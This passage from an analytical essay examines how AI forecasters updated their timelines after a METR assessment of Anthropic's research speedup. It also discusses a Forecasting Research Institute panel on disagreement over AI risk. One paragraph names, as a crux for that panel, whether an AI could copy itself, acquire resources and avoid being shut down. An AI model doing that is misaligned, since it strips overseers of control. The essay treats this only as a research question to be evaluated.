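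Mowshowitz barely moved, while Davidson, Cotra and the AI Futures Project moved towards him. We would expect this pattern if an evaluator had confirmed a lab's claims to people who trusted the evaluator more than the lab. So there was probably some real convergence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models and, to a lesser extent, on dates.

Inattention could also explain this pattern. Some forecasters may have overlooked the figure of 1.5 in a long technical document in September, then noticed METR's report because the press covered it. The AI Futures Project is the clearest case of distrust, because it had studied Anthropic's surveys in August and explained why it discounted them. Davidson wrote only that the speedup was larger than he had realised, which is consistent with either distrust or inattention.

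The updates also weren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's essay, Greenblatt helped write its model, and the AI Futures Project used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Cotra also works for METR, whose report she was judging. These forecasters' agreement shows that a close group of researchers found the report persuasive, but it is much weaker evidence of how someone with no ties to METR would react.

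At most, the assessment could have shifted the timelines of this group and of Kapoor and colleagues equally, without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose one forecaster expects society to change a year after AI can do the necessary work, and another expects it to take 15 years. If METR persuades both that the AI will arrive two years sooner, both move their dates two years earlier and remain 14 years apart. The forecasters who accept the assessment also disagree about what follows from it. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, while Davidson thinks the evidence for an accelerating feedback loop "could still go either way".

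The assessment also started a new dispute, mostly about Anthropic's redactions. Naam and Brinsa both criticise the secrecy without accusing METR of slanting its conclusions, and dprkay disagrees about what to infer from the graph, reading much of the acceleration as a single jump. Gyges's objections to METR's free tokens and social ties are about the organisation in general. People who reject METR's independence altogether may have had little to add in November, because they could dismiss this report for the same reasons as the earlier ones.

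The published reactions probably exaggerate how much people's views moved. People whose views change sharply have more reason to write an essay within two weeks than people whose views barely change. Of these commentators, only the AI Futures Project had published a probability for this speedup in advance. The others described their earlier views afterwards, when it's easy to misremember how surprised they were. The assessment also covered only one lab, so a forecaster who thinks Anthropic is unusual could accept all its findings and barely change their view of the industry.

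### A panel built to measure disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided some of these problems in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong track records, gave 0.12%. The two groups discussed the subject for weeks, and neither moved much towards the other.

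The participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would worry less if no such finding came.

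Even so, the institute expected one of its best short-term cruxes to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap, or 5%. That is an average over the possible answers, so some answers could have a much larger effect. A question with a one-in-ten chance of halving the gap, and no effect otherwise, would also close 5% of it on average.

METR's November assessment doesn't answer the panel's question, because a lab's research can speed up without any AI being able to survive on its own. The panel was also forecasting catastrophe, which depends on much more than when powerful AI arrives. But the small expected effect helps explain why METR's report changed some people's views so much and others' so little. The AI Futures Project's forecasters share a model and disagree mainly about its inputs, so a surprising measurement of one input affected all of them at once. The panel's two groups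 disagreed about how the world works, as Kapoor and colleagues do with the AI Futures Project. A better measurement of one lab's speed addresses only a small part of that disagreement.
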